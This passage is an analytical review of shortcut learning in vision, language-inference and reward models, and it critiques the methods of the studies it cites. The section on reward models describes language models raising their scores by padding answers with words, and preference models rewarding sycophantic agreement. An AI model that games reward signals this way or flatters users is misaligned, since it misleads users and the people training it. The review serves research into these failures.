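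The fish figures are harder to interpret because even the network trained on class labels, whose heat maps showed it concentrating on the fish, lost 2.0 points on images with people and 4.3 on images without them. Some of each model's loss therefore probably comes from the changed selection of images. On images with people, Barlow Twins lost 7.5 points, clearly more than the label-trained network, but SimCLR lost 3.6 and CLIP lost 2.7, which are too close to 2.0 for the accuracies alone to prove much.

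The types of mistake are better evidence. People appear most often with six of the fish species, including coho salmon, tench and sturgeon. When SimCLR and Barlow Twins misclassified images with people, they named one of these six more than 70% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the network trained on class labels. So both models seem to treat a person as a sign of certain fish. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute this to weak fish features in the vectors, which leave the classifier with little else to use.

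### Defect detectors that depend on image noise

Kauffmann and colleagues also tested models that detect manufacturing defects in photographs of products such as bottles, pills and planks of wood. These models are trained only on flawless examples and flag a new photograph if it differs too much from them. The simplest model, D2Neighbors, measures the difference pixel by pixel. The researchers kept five product types on which it did well, and its F1 score on these averaged 0.92 out of a possible 1. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of defects found.

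They then replaced the crude method of shrinking the photographs with a better one that smooths out noise. The model's F1 score dropped to 0.80, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%. The new method improved image quality but removed fine-grained noise across the picture that the model had used as part of its evidence for a defect. PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector built on a pretrained network, fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

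This is a shortcut only in a loose sense, because training used no labels that a cue could fit, and D2Neighbors has no learned features that could have favoured noise over scratches. Some of the drop in performance may also come from calibration. Smoother images get lower scores overall, so a threshold set on noisy images is too high for them, and a new threshold might recover some of the missed defects. The failure still matters in practice, since a factory that upgraded its image software would have no obvious reason to recheck the detector.

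### A search through CLIP's features

Researchers in the cases so far examined a few classes closely, while Dreyer and colleagues searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for shortcuts. They used CLIP as its developers intended, comparing each image with the name of every class, and used a second model to split CLIP's image vectors into up to 30,000 features that people could try to interpret.

For each class, they first measured how much each feature usually contributes to the match between the class name and pictures in that class. Then they looked at pictures from other classes that CLIP matched strongly with the name. If a feature contributed at least three standard deviations more to such a match than it normally did, the program flagged it and a person inspected the pictures. This produced over 220 failure cases of four kinds.

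To measure how serious the failures were, the researchers tested how well a model could separate true pictures of a class from misleading ones. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen true picture scores higher than a randomly chosen misleading one, so guessing gives 0.5. They compared CLIP's matching of images to class names with linear classifiers trained on the same image vectors. They also tried prompts that added a longer description of the class and phrases such as "an image of".

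| Kind of failure | Cases | CLIP compared with linear classifiers | Change in CLIP's AUC with fuller prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word with several meanings, such as "crane" | 76 | Worse | +0.151 |
| Compound noun, such as "Egyptian cat" | 78 | Worse | +0.055 |
| Text printed in the image | 21 | Worse | +0.117 |
| Spurious correlation | 57 | Better | −0.005 |

About two-thirds of these cases aren't shortcuts in the usual sense. A photograph of a building-site crane matches the word "crane", and the error arises because the word doesn't specify the bird. The rest are 21 cases of printed text and 57 spurious correlations. Fuller prompts helped with the printed text but made no measurable difference to the spurious correlations, which makes sense if the problem is what CLIP associates with a class rather than how the prompt describes it.

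CLIP's advantage on spurious correlations may partly reflect the choice of cues. The test included 50 cues that other researchers had documented in ImageNet (it's unclear whether the count of 57 includes them). The linear classifiers were trained on ImageNet labels and could have learned cues specific to that dataset, while the name matching used no ImageNet labels. A test built around cues that CLIP learned from web data might reverse the result. For the other three kinds, the selection worked against CLIP, because the test included a picture only if CLIP had strongly matched it with the wrong name.

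The count is the number of distinct problems the search found in one CLIP model. It also can't be read as a failure rate, because some of the problems may affect only a handful of pictures. Some of the features the search found respond to watermarks, image captions and car logos, so CLIP's sensitivity to print goes well beyond the single logo in the truck experiment.

### How much does CLIP depend on backgrounds?

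Backgrounds are the standard example of a shortcut cue, but researchers disagree about how much they matter to CLIP. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced CounterAnimals, a set of photographs of 45 kinds of animal. Each kind has an easy set and a hard set, and the hard set is meant to show the animal against less typical backgrounds. CLIP is less accurate on the hard sets, which Wang and colleagues regard as evidence that it relies on backgrounds.

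Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, reject that inference. They say the photographs were divided into easy and hard sets according to CLIP's own accuracy, which would make a gap between the sets almost inevitable. The sets also differ in more than their backgrounds; the flamingos, for example, have contrasting poses. CounterAnimals can therefore show that CLIP is less accurate on some natural photographs of an animal than on others, but the accuracy gap alone doesn't show why.

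To look for the reason, Agarwal and colleagues drew a heat map for each wrong answer. If the map overlapped mainly with the background, they counted the error as background-driven. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy images and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the share of background-driven errors was nearly the same, at 6.23% and 7.26%. In 60.4% of errors across both sets, CLIP confused animals that look alike, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

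These percentages appear to be shares of the errors, not of all images, since 60.4% is higher than the error rate in either set. If so, multiplying them by the error rates gives the share of images in each set that were misclassified because of the background. The last row of the table comes from a later experiment in which Agarwal and colleagues replaced the backgrounds.

| Images | Misclassified | Background-driven share of errors | Background-driven errors as a share of all images |
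|---|---|---|---|
| CounterAnimals, easy | 32.1% | 6.23% | 2.0% |
| CounterAnimals, hard | 46.6% | 7.26% | 3.4% |
| Replaced backgrounds | 47.8% | 15.6% | 7.5% |

Background-driven errors are thus more common in the hard set than they appear from the similar percentages. But they account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap between the two sets, which supports the objection to CounterAnimals.

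Counting errors in this way misses much of the background's influence on CLIP. It leaves out correct answers, which can also depend on the background. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, show a water ouzel, a bird of fast streams, that CLIP recognized by the water. The method also groups other foreground objects with the animal, although a bucket next to it may be just as much a shortcut cue as the scenery.

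The method can also misidentify the cause of an error. Suppose a model recognizes polar bears partly by the animal and partly by the snow. Given a polar bear on grass, it can use only the animal, and it may answer "brown bear". The heat map would cover the animal, so the method would count the error as driven by the foreground, even though the model would have been right if the snow had been there. Heat maps of errors can't show which regions a right answer would have needed, only which regions supported the wrong one.

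Agarwal and colleagues built COVAR, a benchmark that changes the background of a photograph while keeping the object. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes, including animals, vehicles and furniture. An image-editing model placed each object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a living room, a snowy landscape and a railway track, producing 33,000 images. CLIP then classified each image by choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet class names.

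Accuracy fell by 23.78 points on average compared with the original photographs. It fell little or not at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels. Some wrong answers plainly came from the setting. CLIP called a spider on a beach a crab, and it often answered "locomotive" or "bullet train" when there was a railway track in the background, whatever the object was.

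This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that backgrounds play a minor part, yet the same researchers found few background-driven errors in CounterAnimals. The table shows how both findings can be true. With replaced backgrounds, heat maps attributed errors to the background in 7.5% of all images, which could explain less than a third of the 23.78 points. Much of the remainder may be cases like the polar bear on grass, where the heat map highlighted the object but CLIP lacked the setting that would normally have helped.

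In another part of COVAR, Agarwal and colleagues also shrank the objects within their scenes, which weakened the signal from the object but not from the background. CLIP's accuracy fell to 25.0%, and the share of its errors driven by the background rose to 33.9%. For example, CLIP had recognized an elephant next to a railway track, but labeled it a "freight car" when it was smaller.

The 23.78-point figure probably overestimates how much CLIP depends on backgrounds in ordinary use. Few photographs show objects in settings as unlikely as a shark in a living room, and giving some weight to the setting usually helps a model. The figure would also include any accuracy lost because the editing model blurred or altered objects, despite its instructions to leave them intact. Agarwal and colleagues report no control for this. One control would be to have the same editing model replace each original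 background with another of the same kind, such as one stream with a different stream, and subtract the resulting loss of accuracy from the 23.78 points.

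## Documented shortcuts in language and reward models

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis, then answers "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if it makes it false, and "neutral" otherwise. A model can often get the right label by answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. This rule fails when the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor", because the words overlap but the actor paid the doctor.

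Negation words are another cue. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in the standard datasets, and *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that their habits left patterns in the wording that helped predict the label. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote the contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". Adding "not" is a quick way to contradict a sentence, so negation came to predict contradiction regardless of the premise. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it performed well. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) trained a similar classifier on MNLI, a collection of about 400,000 pairs. It reached 54.3% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing.

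McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS for the overlap cue. Half its sentence pairs are entailments, and in the other half the hypothesis reuses words from the premise but doesn't follow from it. They concluded that BERT, then a leading language model, behaved as if it relied on overlap. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, trained BERT on MNLI again and measured 52.4% accuracy on HANS, about the same as guessing. The model recognized nearly all the entailments, but its accuracy on the three kinds of misleading pair was 9.5%, 5.3% and 1.4%.

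*Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (Du, Manjunatha et al., 2021) found that natural language understanding models pick up shortcut words very early in training, as the two-feature model described earlier would predict.

### How newer models do

Newer models do much better on HANS. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, measured 82% accuracy for GPT-4o without training it on the task. GPT-4o must have answered at least 64% of the misleading pairs correctly, even if it got every entailment right. But HANS has been public since 2019, so GPT-4o may have seen it in training.

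Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested whether eight large language models relied on cues by deleting words from their inputs. Deleting the nouns from the hypothesis about the bamboo sticks leaves "A is not taking for any of her", which is nearly meaningless but still contains "not". They measured how much of a model's accuracy above chance remained after the deletion. If chance is 33%, a model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 67% keeps about 60% of its accuracy above chance.

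Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compared MNLI with ANLI, a dataset that Nie, Williams and colleagues introduced in *Adversarial NLI* (2019). ANLI's annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models, which left fewer cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also made new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, either in MNLI's style or under instructions that ruled out the best-known cues, and volunteers checked the labels.

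| Model | MNLI | ANLI | New pairs, MNLI style | New pairs, cues avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% | 72% | 47% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% | 75% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% | 73% | 54% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% | 54% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% | 60% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% | 53% | 49% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% | 52% | 37% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons before answering) | 43% | 38% | 50% | 42% |

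*Share of above-chance accuracy that each model kept without nouns.*

All eight models kept more on the new pairs in MNLI's style. Memorization can't explain this, because none of the models could have seen the pairs. When the researchers instead deleted everything except nouns and verbs, which removed words like "not" and "never", the order reversed in all seven models they tested, which kept 42–59% on MNLI-style pairs and 62–74% on the others. That reversal is the best evidence that the models were getting the answer from the small words.

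The deletion test shows that a model can fall back on those words once the intended feature is gone, but not that it depends on them when it can read the whole sentence. On intact pairs without the known cues, the models scored 93–98%, only 0.8 to 5 points below their scores on the MNLI-style pairs. The two styles also differ in other ways, such as hypothesis length, and most pairs had a single annotator.

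Evidence about overlap in newer models is more limited. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B did best on metaphor datasets with high overlap between premise and hypothesis, but sentence length varied along with overlap.

Replacing crowd workers with a language model wouldn't necessarily remove the cues from new data. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained on human-written hypotheses alone scored 72% on human-written test pairs and 88% on pairs written by GPT-4.

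### Shortcuts from the prompt

A language model can pick up a shortcut without any change to its weights. During in-context learning, the user puts a few solved examples in the prompt, followed by a new case. The model predicts each word from all the text before it, so a pattern in the examples can change how likely each answer is. If every example that mentions flowers is labeled "positive", the model may answer "positive" to a complaint about a florist. The effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt.

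Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, call these acquired shortcuts. In experiments their survey describes, models performed worse when researchers planted a trigger, such as a particular word or sign, in the examples with one label. The order of the labels also affects performance, and if "A" is the answer to most of the examples, a model becomes more likely to answer "A" when "B" is correct.

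Other preferences, which Song and colleagues call instinctive, come from training and are present regardless of the examples. They cite a test in which GPT-4 was asked to decode text whose letters had each been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It scored at least 50% for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the most common ones, and under 3% for every other shift. The rule is the same for every shift, so a model that had learned it should not fail this way.

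Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested whether examples could teach a model to use the cues that remain when nouns are removed. Training on such examples helped somewhat. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 72.8% on MNLI pairs without nouns after ordinary training and 77.7% after training on pairs without nouns. The researchers then gave OLMo 3 32B five solved examples in the prompt, either intact or without nouns. With either kind of example, the model kept 72% of its above-chance accuracy on MNLI when nouns were removed from the test pairs, and 31% on the first part of ANLI. This doesn't contradict the experiments with planted triggers, since five examples balanced across the labels give little evidence that any particular word goes with a particular label.

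### UNMASK: proposing a shortcut and testing it

Correlations between words and labels are easy to find in a dataset, but a model trained on that dataset may not use them. Ravuru and Srivastava built UNMASK to check automatically whether a model does. GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. One such pattern is "the hypothesis contains a word from this list of negations." Because each pattern is code, UNMASK can run it on the whole sample to test whether it predicts a label, then repeat the test on held-out examples.

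| Stage, for 5,000 MNLI examples | Patterns left |
|---|---|
| Proposals from GPT-4o | 625 |
| Duplicates and near-identical descriptions removed | 395 |
| Faulty code removed | 301 |
| Patterns with similar descriptions and matching examples merged | 172 |
| Statistical tests, then the ten best | 10 |
| Confirmed in BERT | 9 |
| Confirmed in RoBERTa | 6 |

The researchers confirmed only 1.4% of the proposals in BERT, but that figure is a poor measure of the proposals' quality, because many were duplicates and the final list was capped at ten. Of the patterns that reached the causal test, 90% passed in BERT and 60% in RoBERTa.

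For the causal test, GPT-4o rewrites an example to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label the same. A second language model labels the rewrite without seeing the correct label, and UNMASK discards the rewrite if the two labels differ. UNMASK then compares the classifier's predictions on the original and the rewrite. A pattern counts as a shortcut if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant. Removing an overlap of more than two words lowered BERT's probability of "entailment" by 15.0 points, and removing negation words from the hypothesis lowered its probability of "contradiction" by 7.9 points.

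Flaws in the rewrites could bias the results in either direction. In one published example, the original hypothesis is that temples in Nepal may not take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". The rewrite removes "no one" but introduces "cannot", which is also a negation but is missing from the list in the code. Edits like this would understate how much a model relies on negation. Removing word overlap forces GPT-4o to paraphrase, which may make the inference harder and so overstate the reliance on overlap. Ravuru and Srivastava also note that the rewrites often remove several patterns together, so each measured effect is an upper bound on what one pattern contributes.

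The only pattern that failed the test in both models pairs "always", "all" or "every" in the premise with "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis. It had the strongest statistical link to its label of the ten patterns, which Ravuru and Srivastava take as a sign that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee a shortcut. This is a poor example because removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points, almost as much as for negation, and the test had only 27 pairs, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The three patterns that BERT used but RoBERTa did not are better evidence for the claim.

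Film reviews served as a check on UNMASK. Words like "excellent" predict a positive review because they express the opinion the label records, so they are closer to an intended feature than a shortcut cue. UNMASK confirmed none of the five word patterns it could test on one review dataset and none of the eight on another.

On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, all ten patterns passed the causal test, including mentions of religions and ethnic groups. BERT's accuracy was 92.6% on average but 59.0% in the worst of 16 groups, each of which combines a label (toxic or non-toxic) with one of eight identities. Ravuru and Srivastava used the confirmed patterns to assemble balanced groups and retrained BERT's final layer on them, which raised worst-group accuracy to 71.8%. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. The shortcuts probably weakened rather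 than disappeared, since the average effect of removing a pattern was 62% smaller when Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the causal test on BERT after this kind of retraining.

### What a reward model learns from a preference

Developers train many chat models partly on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns to score answers so that the scores predict these choices, and the developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

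P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r is the reward model's score. The loss is −log of the probability that the reward model gave to the actual choice.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so any property that tends to separate preferred answers from rejected ones can lower it. Suppose people compare 100 pairs and always choose the more accurate answer, which is also the longer one in 80 pairs. A reward model that only counts words then predicts 80 of the 100 choices correctly. Training a language model on these scores worsens the problem, because the language model can raise its score by adding words without becoming more accurate. As it does so, length becomes a less reliable sign of accuracy.

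In 2024, Singhal and colleagues reported that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement that language models gained from training on human feedback. Zhang and colleagues found in a 2025 paper that reward models favour formats such as lists and emojis, and that biased examples making up less than 1% of the training data could create such a preference. Sharma and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. They found in 2023 that both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

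Ravuru and Srivastava ran the discovery stages of UNMASK on RewardBench2, a 2025 benchmark for reward models. The table gives some of the patterns they found. The last column follows from their odds ratios.

| Part of the benchmark | Pattern in the answer | Outcome | Share with the pattern | Approximate share without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 82% | 42% |
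| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 81% | 41% |
| Safety | Apologetic words | Preferred | 89% | 24% |
| Factuality | Section headers | Preferred | 47% | 24% |

Long answers and lists mostly lose in the Focus part, whereas the usual bias favours them. A reward model that favours length would do badly there, but one that penalizes length could do well without judging the content. The apologies are harder to classify because they often come with a refusal, which is the right response to a dangerous request, so the pattern is partly the intended feature. Ravuru and Srivastava liken it to sycophancy, but refusing a request is hardly agreeing with the user.

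These are correlations in a benchmark, and the researchers didn't test any reward model on them. In UNMASK's results, RoBERTa ignored some of the patterns that BERT used, so reward models may not rely on all of these correlations either.

A preference is a weak label, like a caption or a hashtag. It records which answer a person chose but not why. If a person prefers a long answer because the short one gives the wrong date, the reward model receives the same label as if the person simply liked long answers. More comparisons won't separate the two explanations if accurate answers still tend to be longer.

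Feedback that gives reasons can distinguish the intended feature from a shortcut, as in "The short answer has the wrong date, and the length doesn't matter." Developers still have to use that feedback to change the model, for instance by adding comparisons in which a short answer with the right date beats a long one with the wrong date, or by editing the model's internal features.

However, people don't always know their own reasons. Someone who favours agreeable answers without noticing may sincerely say they chose an answer because it was clearer. Clever Hans's questioners similarly didn't know they were moving their heads. To detect this, researchers would have to show people pairs of answers that differ only in whether they agree with the user, and see which ones people choose.

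## Whether larger models or better data remove shortcuts

If larger models or cleaner data removed shortcuts, nobody would have to find the cues and correct them one by one. Sarridis and colleagues tested whether they do, using 194 public vision-language models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts). The models were trained on the 24 datasets mentioned earlier, the smallest of which has 13 million image-text pairs.

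The tests were zero-shot, meaning the models had no training for the task. Each model compared an image with short texts such as "a photo of a sedan car" and chose the closest match. Any shortcut it used must therefore have come from its original training.

### Blond men and country cars in the city

CelebA, the hair-colour test described earlier, has a single cue, gender, and the worst group is usually blond men.

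Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built the UrbanCars dataset for *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* by pasting a car and a second object onto a background. The label is the type of car, with sedans and hatchbacks counted as "urban" and trucks and vans as "country". The background and the second object are cues that can also be urban, such as an alley or a fire hydrant, or country, such as a forest road or a cow. The combinations of car, background and object make eight groups. In the training set, each cue independently matches the label in 95% of images, so both contradict it in only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. The test set has equal numbers of images from each group. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports that an ordinary image network trained on UrbanCars reached 98.5% accuracy at the training set's group proportions but 20.0% in its worst group.

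The vision-language models were not trained on that dataset, so their mistakes would reflect associations in their own data, such as pickups appearing more often on farm tracks than in alleys.

But a low worst-group score on UrbanCars can have causes other than a shortcut. A model that leans towards "truck" for every picture will do badly on sedans whatever the background. The models trained on the smallest dataset, CommonPool-13M, recognized only 3.8% of ImageNet images and averaged 21.2% in their worst UrbanCars group, where tossing a coin would score about 50% in each group. A bias towards one label seems a more likely explanation than a shortcut. The prompts may also cause errors, since the "country" ones name trucks, jeeps and pickups but not vans.

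Li and colleagues warned that worst-group accuracy is a poor measure when there are several cues at once. They preferred to measure how far accuracy falls when one cue or both contradict the label. That measure averages over both kinds of car, which would cancel much of a model's general tendency to predict "truck".

### What happens as models grow

Sarridis and colleagues ranked the models by size and by accuracy, then calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

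| Ranked by | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training dataset | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

ImageNet accuracy also correlates only weakly with performance on UrbanCars (0.27). Three models that scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet scored 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on their worst UrbanCars group.

The benefit of size depended on which cue contradicted the label. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both cues agreed with the label and 0.49 when only the background contradicted it. It fell to 0.25 when only the object contradicted the label and to 0.16 when both cues did, so the object seems to matter much more than the background. Sarridis and colleagues conclude that larger models exploit context better, which helps when the context is right. That's plausible, but the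 correlation stayed positive even on the hardest images, so larger models weren't generally worse on them.

Correlations across 194 models don't separate the effect of size from that of other differences between the models, so Sarridis and colleagues compared 26 pairs of smaller and larger models, drawn from 11 sets in which the models differed only in size. On average, the larger model scored 2.63 points higher on ImageNet, 0.56 lower on CelebA and 4.22 lower on UrbanCars. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of the 26 pairs. On UrbanCars, it did better in 12 pairs, worse in 13 and the same in one.

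These are the sets with at least three sizes, each listed from smallest to largest.

| Training data, image width in pixels | ImageNet accuracy (%) | UrbanCars worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B, 224 | 75.2, 77.9, 77.5, 80.1 | 72.8, 48.8, 70.0, 78.4 |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B, 224 | 77.9, 79.5, 80.9 | 48.0, 26.8, 55.6 |
| DataComp-1B, 224 | 79.6, 81.5, 82.7 | 52.8, 79.2, 58.4 |
| DataComp-1B, 336 | 80.3, 81.8, 82.9 | 58.4, 78.4, 58.4 |
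| WebLI-10B, 256 | 79.3, 82.3, 84.5 | 82.4, 34.4, 50.4 |
| WebLI-10B, 384 | 80.7, 83.2, 85.0 | 78.4, 38.4, 73.6 |

The UrbanCars scores vary too much to show a trend. The test set has 1,000 images, according to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), or about 125 per group. A score near 50% therefore has a sampling error of about 4.5 points, which is too small to explain swings of 20 to 48 points. The swings might come from chance differences between training runs, or from prompt wording that suits one model better than another.

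The average loss of 4.22 points also depends heavily on one dataset. The nine of 26 pairs trained on WebLI-10B, Google's multilingual web collection, lost 14.9 points on average, while the other 17 gained 1.5. Some pairs also share a model, since a set of three models yields three pairs. The matched comparisons are therefore good evidence that size doesn't reliably help on UrbanCars, but weak evidence that it hurts.

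The correlation of 0.05 rose to 0.19 when Sarridis and colleagues repeated the tests with 80 prompt templates. That is still weak, but with 194 models it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The correlation with dataset size rose from 0.41 to 0.49.

### Three ways to curate web data

Dataset size looks like the more promising factor, though part of its correlation comes from tiny datasets that produce poor models. Comparing LAION-400M with LAION-2B is cleaner because the two are similar except in size. In otherwise matched models, training on the larger dataset raised the worst-group score on UrbanCars from 52.0% to 66.0% when the models divided images into patches 32 pixels wide, but only from 66.4% to 67.2% with 16-pixel patches, which preserve more detail.

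Curation changes both which image-text pairs a model sees and how many. **Filtering by image-text similarity** discards pairs that an existing CLIP model scores as poor matches. LAION-2B's collectors used this method. *DataComp* (2023) tested such filters on one pool of 12.8 billion pairs, with the network and amount of training fixed, and found that keeping about the 30% of pairs with the highest scores worked best.

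**Filtering by a trained network** replaces the off-the-shelf CLIP model with one trained specifically to filter data. *Data Filtering Networks* (2023) introduced this method. According to *HyperCLIP* (2024), the network behind one widely used selection was trained on 357 million pairs that people had checked, and then on ImageNet and other datasets. DFN-2B consists of the 15% of the 12.8 billion pairs that such a network ranked highest, according to *Scalable Pre-training of Large Autoregressive Image Models* (2024).

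**Balancing by topic** is the approach of MetaCLIP, which Xu and colleagues introduced in *Demystifying CLIP Data*. It matches captions against a list of concepts and selects a subset balanced across them, without judging whether each picture fits its caption. *The Benefits of Balance* (2024) describes the balancing step as resampling the data to make the keywords closer to equally common.

Filtering improves ordinary accuracy. In the *DataComp* experiments with the largest pool, a model trained on the unfiltered data reached 72.3% on ImageNet. Keeping only the 30% of examples whose images and captions matched best raised this to 76.4%, and also requiring that the images resemble ImageNet's raised it to 79.2%. On six variants of ImageNet, such as sketches and objects in unusual positions, the three models averaged 61.2%, 65.5% and 67.9%, so each scored about 11 points lower than on ImageNet.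 There is no sign here that filtering made the models less dependent on familiar conditions, though the variants don't test for particular shortcuts.

### A gap of 25 points

Sarridis and colleagues report a much stronger result for curation. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset, averaged 78.7% accuracy in their worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which the researchers describe as unfiltered. They attribute the difference to curation alone.

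However, the models differ in more than their data. Those trained on DFNDR-2B seem to come almost entirely from MobileCLIP2, a family of mostly compact models whose averages nearly match the dataset's on all three tests. Their training also used dataset reinforcement, which adds machine-written captions and stronger models' outputs for the new model to imitate. DFN-2B uses a filtering network without reinforcement, and its models averaged only 62.8%.

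The five CommonCrawl models average 54.1%, but their scores differ by size. The two smallest scored 70.8% and 69.2%, while the three larger ones scored 48.0%, 26.8% and 55.6%. Matched comparisons with other datasets are available for the small design.

| Training data, same small CLIP design | UrbanCars worst group, 16-pixel patches | 32-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | 70.8% | 69.2% |
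| LAION-2B | 67.2% | 66.0% |
| DataComp-1B | 61.2% | 70.4% |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 71.2% | 54.4% |
| LAION-400M | 66.4% | 52.0% |
| OpenAI-400M | 51.2% | 29.6% |

In this design the supposedly unfiltered dataset ranks at or near the top, so architecture, size and reinforcement could explain most of the 25 points. The table also shows that the effects of data are hard to predict. Xu and colleagues designed MetaCLIP-400M to imitate OpenAI's dataset, yet it scored at least 20 points higher in both columns.

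There is some evidence that curation helps larger networks. CLIP models of size "H" scored 84.8% when trained on DFN-5B, a larger dataset selected by a filtering network, compared with 48.8% when trained on LAION-2B and 26.8% when trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B. But scores in the earlier table jumped most erratically at this size, and each figure comes from a single model.

CommonCrawl-2.5B is probably filtered too. The Hugging Face page *metaclip-h14-fullcc2.5b* describes a MetaCLIP model trained on 2.5 billion Common Crawl pairs. All 194 models come from OpenCLIP, which offers this 2.5-billion version, according to a copy of MetaCLIP's instructions on Ecosyste.ms. If this is the same dataset, the headline comparison is between two kinds of curation.

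Sarridis and colleagues also call the CommonPool datasets unfiltered, but their CommonPool results appear to include models trained on filtered data. They report an average ImageNet accuracy of 74.7% for CommonPool-12.8B, which equals the mean for three models in *DataComp*, one trained on the whole pool (72.3%) and two on filtered parts of it (75.5% and 76.4%). The smaller pools show the same pattern, and a list on GitHub, *datasets for pretrained models*, includes a CommonPool model whose name indicates that its data was selected with CLIP. The study therefore appears to have no fully unfiltered baseline for measuring how curation affects shortcuts.

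### What a filter lets through

The filters in *Data Filtering Networks* score each image-caption pair separately. Such a filter can reject a football photograph captioned "cheap flights". But it can't detect that nearly all the pictures captioned "game" show a grass pitch, because each of those pairs is a good match and the correlation exists only across the collection.

Li and colleagues found a case of this in real data. Many ImageNet training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark across the middle, often the name of a carton factory. When the researchers added a similar watermark to all of ImageNet's validation images, an ordinary network's overall accuracy dropped from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points.

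The overall accuracy of CLIP models fell much less, by 3.6 to 4.9 points, but their accuracy on cartons still rose by 12 to 16 points, or six to eight of the 50 carton images in ImageNet's validation set. The largest model, trained on LAION-2B, gained the most on cartons. Li and colleagues also found watermarked cartons in LAION. Similarity filtering would not be expected to remove them, because a watermarked photograph of a carton still matches the word "carton".

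Balancing by topic can also leave correlations within a topic intact. Suppose 10,000 captions mention a game and 9,800 of the pictures show a pitch. If balancing keeps 1,000 of these pairs at random, about 980 will still show a pitch. Adding "basketball" and "empty stadium" to the list of concepts could help, because those rarer pictures would then make up more of the data. Stojnić and colleagues weakened a correlation more directly by balancing topics within each combination of camera settings, but this requires knowing the cue in advance.

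A filter can also strengthen a cue. Suppose the CLIP model doing the filtering relies partly on pitches, so it keeps 30% of the football pictures captioned "game" but only 15% of the basketball ones. Of 490 football and 10 basketball pictures, it would keep about 147 and 1.5. The basketball pictures, which are the exceptions to the cue, would fall from one in 50 to one in 99. Lin and colleagues found that CLIP filtering similarly favors pictures with printed words that repeat the caption. *LAION-5B* (2022) warns that filtering by similarity may worsen biases already in CLIP.

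*Who's in and who's out?* (2024) audited CLIP filtering on *DataComp*'s pool and found that the filter excluded data about some demographic groups more often than others, which increased existing imbalances. The audit had to infer people's demographics from the images and texts, and it measured the data rather than the behaviour of models trained on it.

*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) compared 131 CLIP models and found that the choice of training data predicted social bias better than any other factor. Models trained on datasets with more sophisticated filtering tended to have more of it. Social bias here means associations between groups of people and other concepts in the model's vectors. A model can have such associations without using them as a shortcut in a given task, so this finding doesn't contradict the high CelebA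 scores of models trained on DFN-5B. It suggests that a filter chosen to improve accuracy won't necessarily make a model less biased.

### Beyond public models and pasted cars

Two benchmarks are too few to show that the number of cues explains why increasing model size stops helping. CelebA consists of real portraits, while UrbanCars puts cows beside sedans in alleys. Such scenes are rare in web photographs, so a model might fail on them because they look odd. CounterAnimal uses real photographs, but it doesn't isolate the background.

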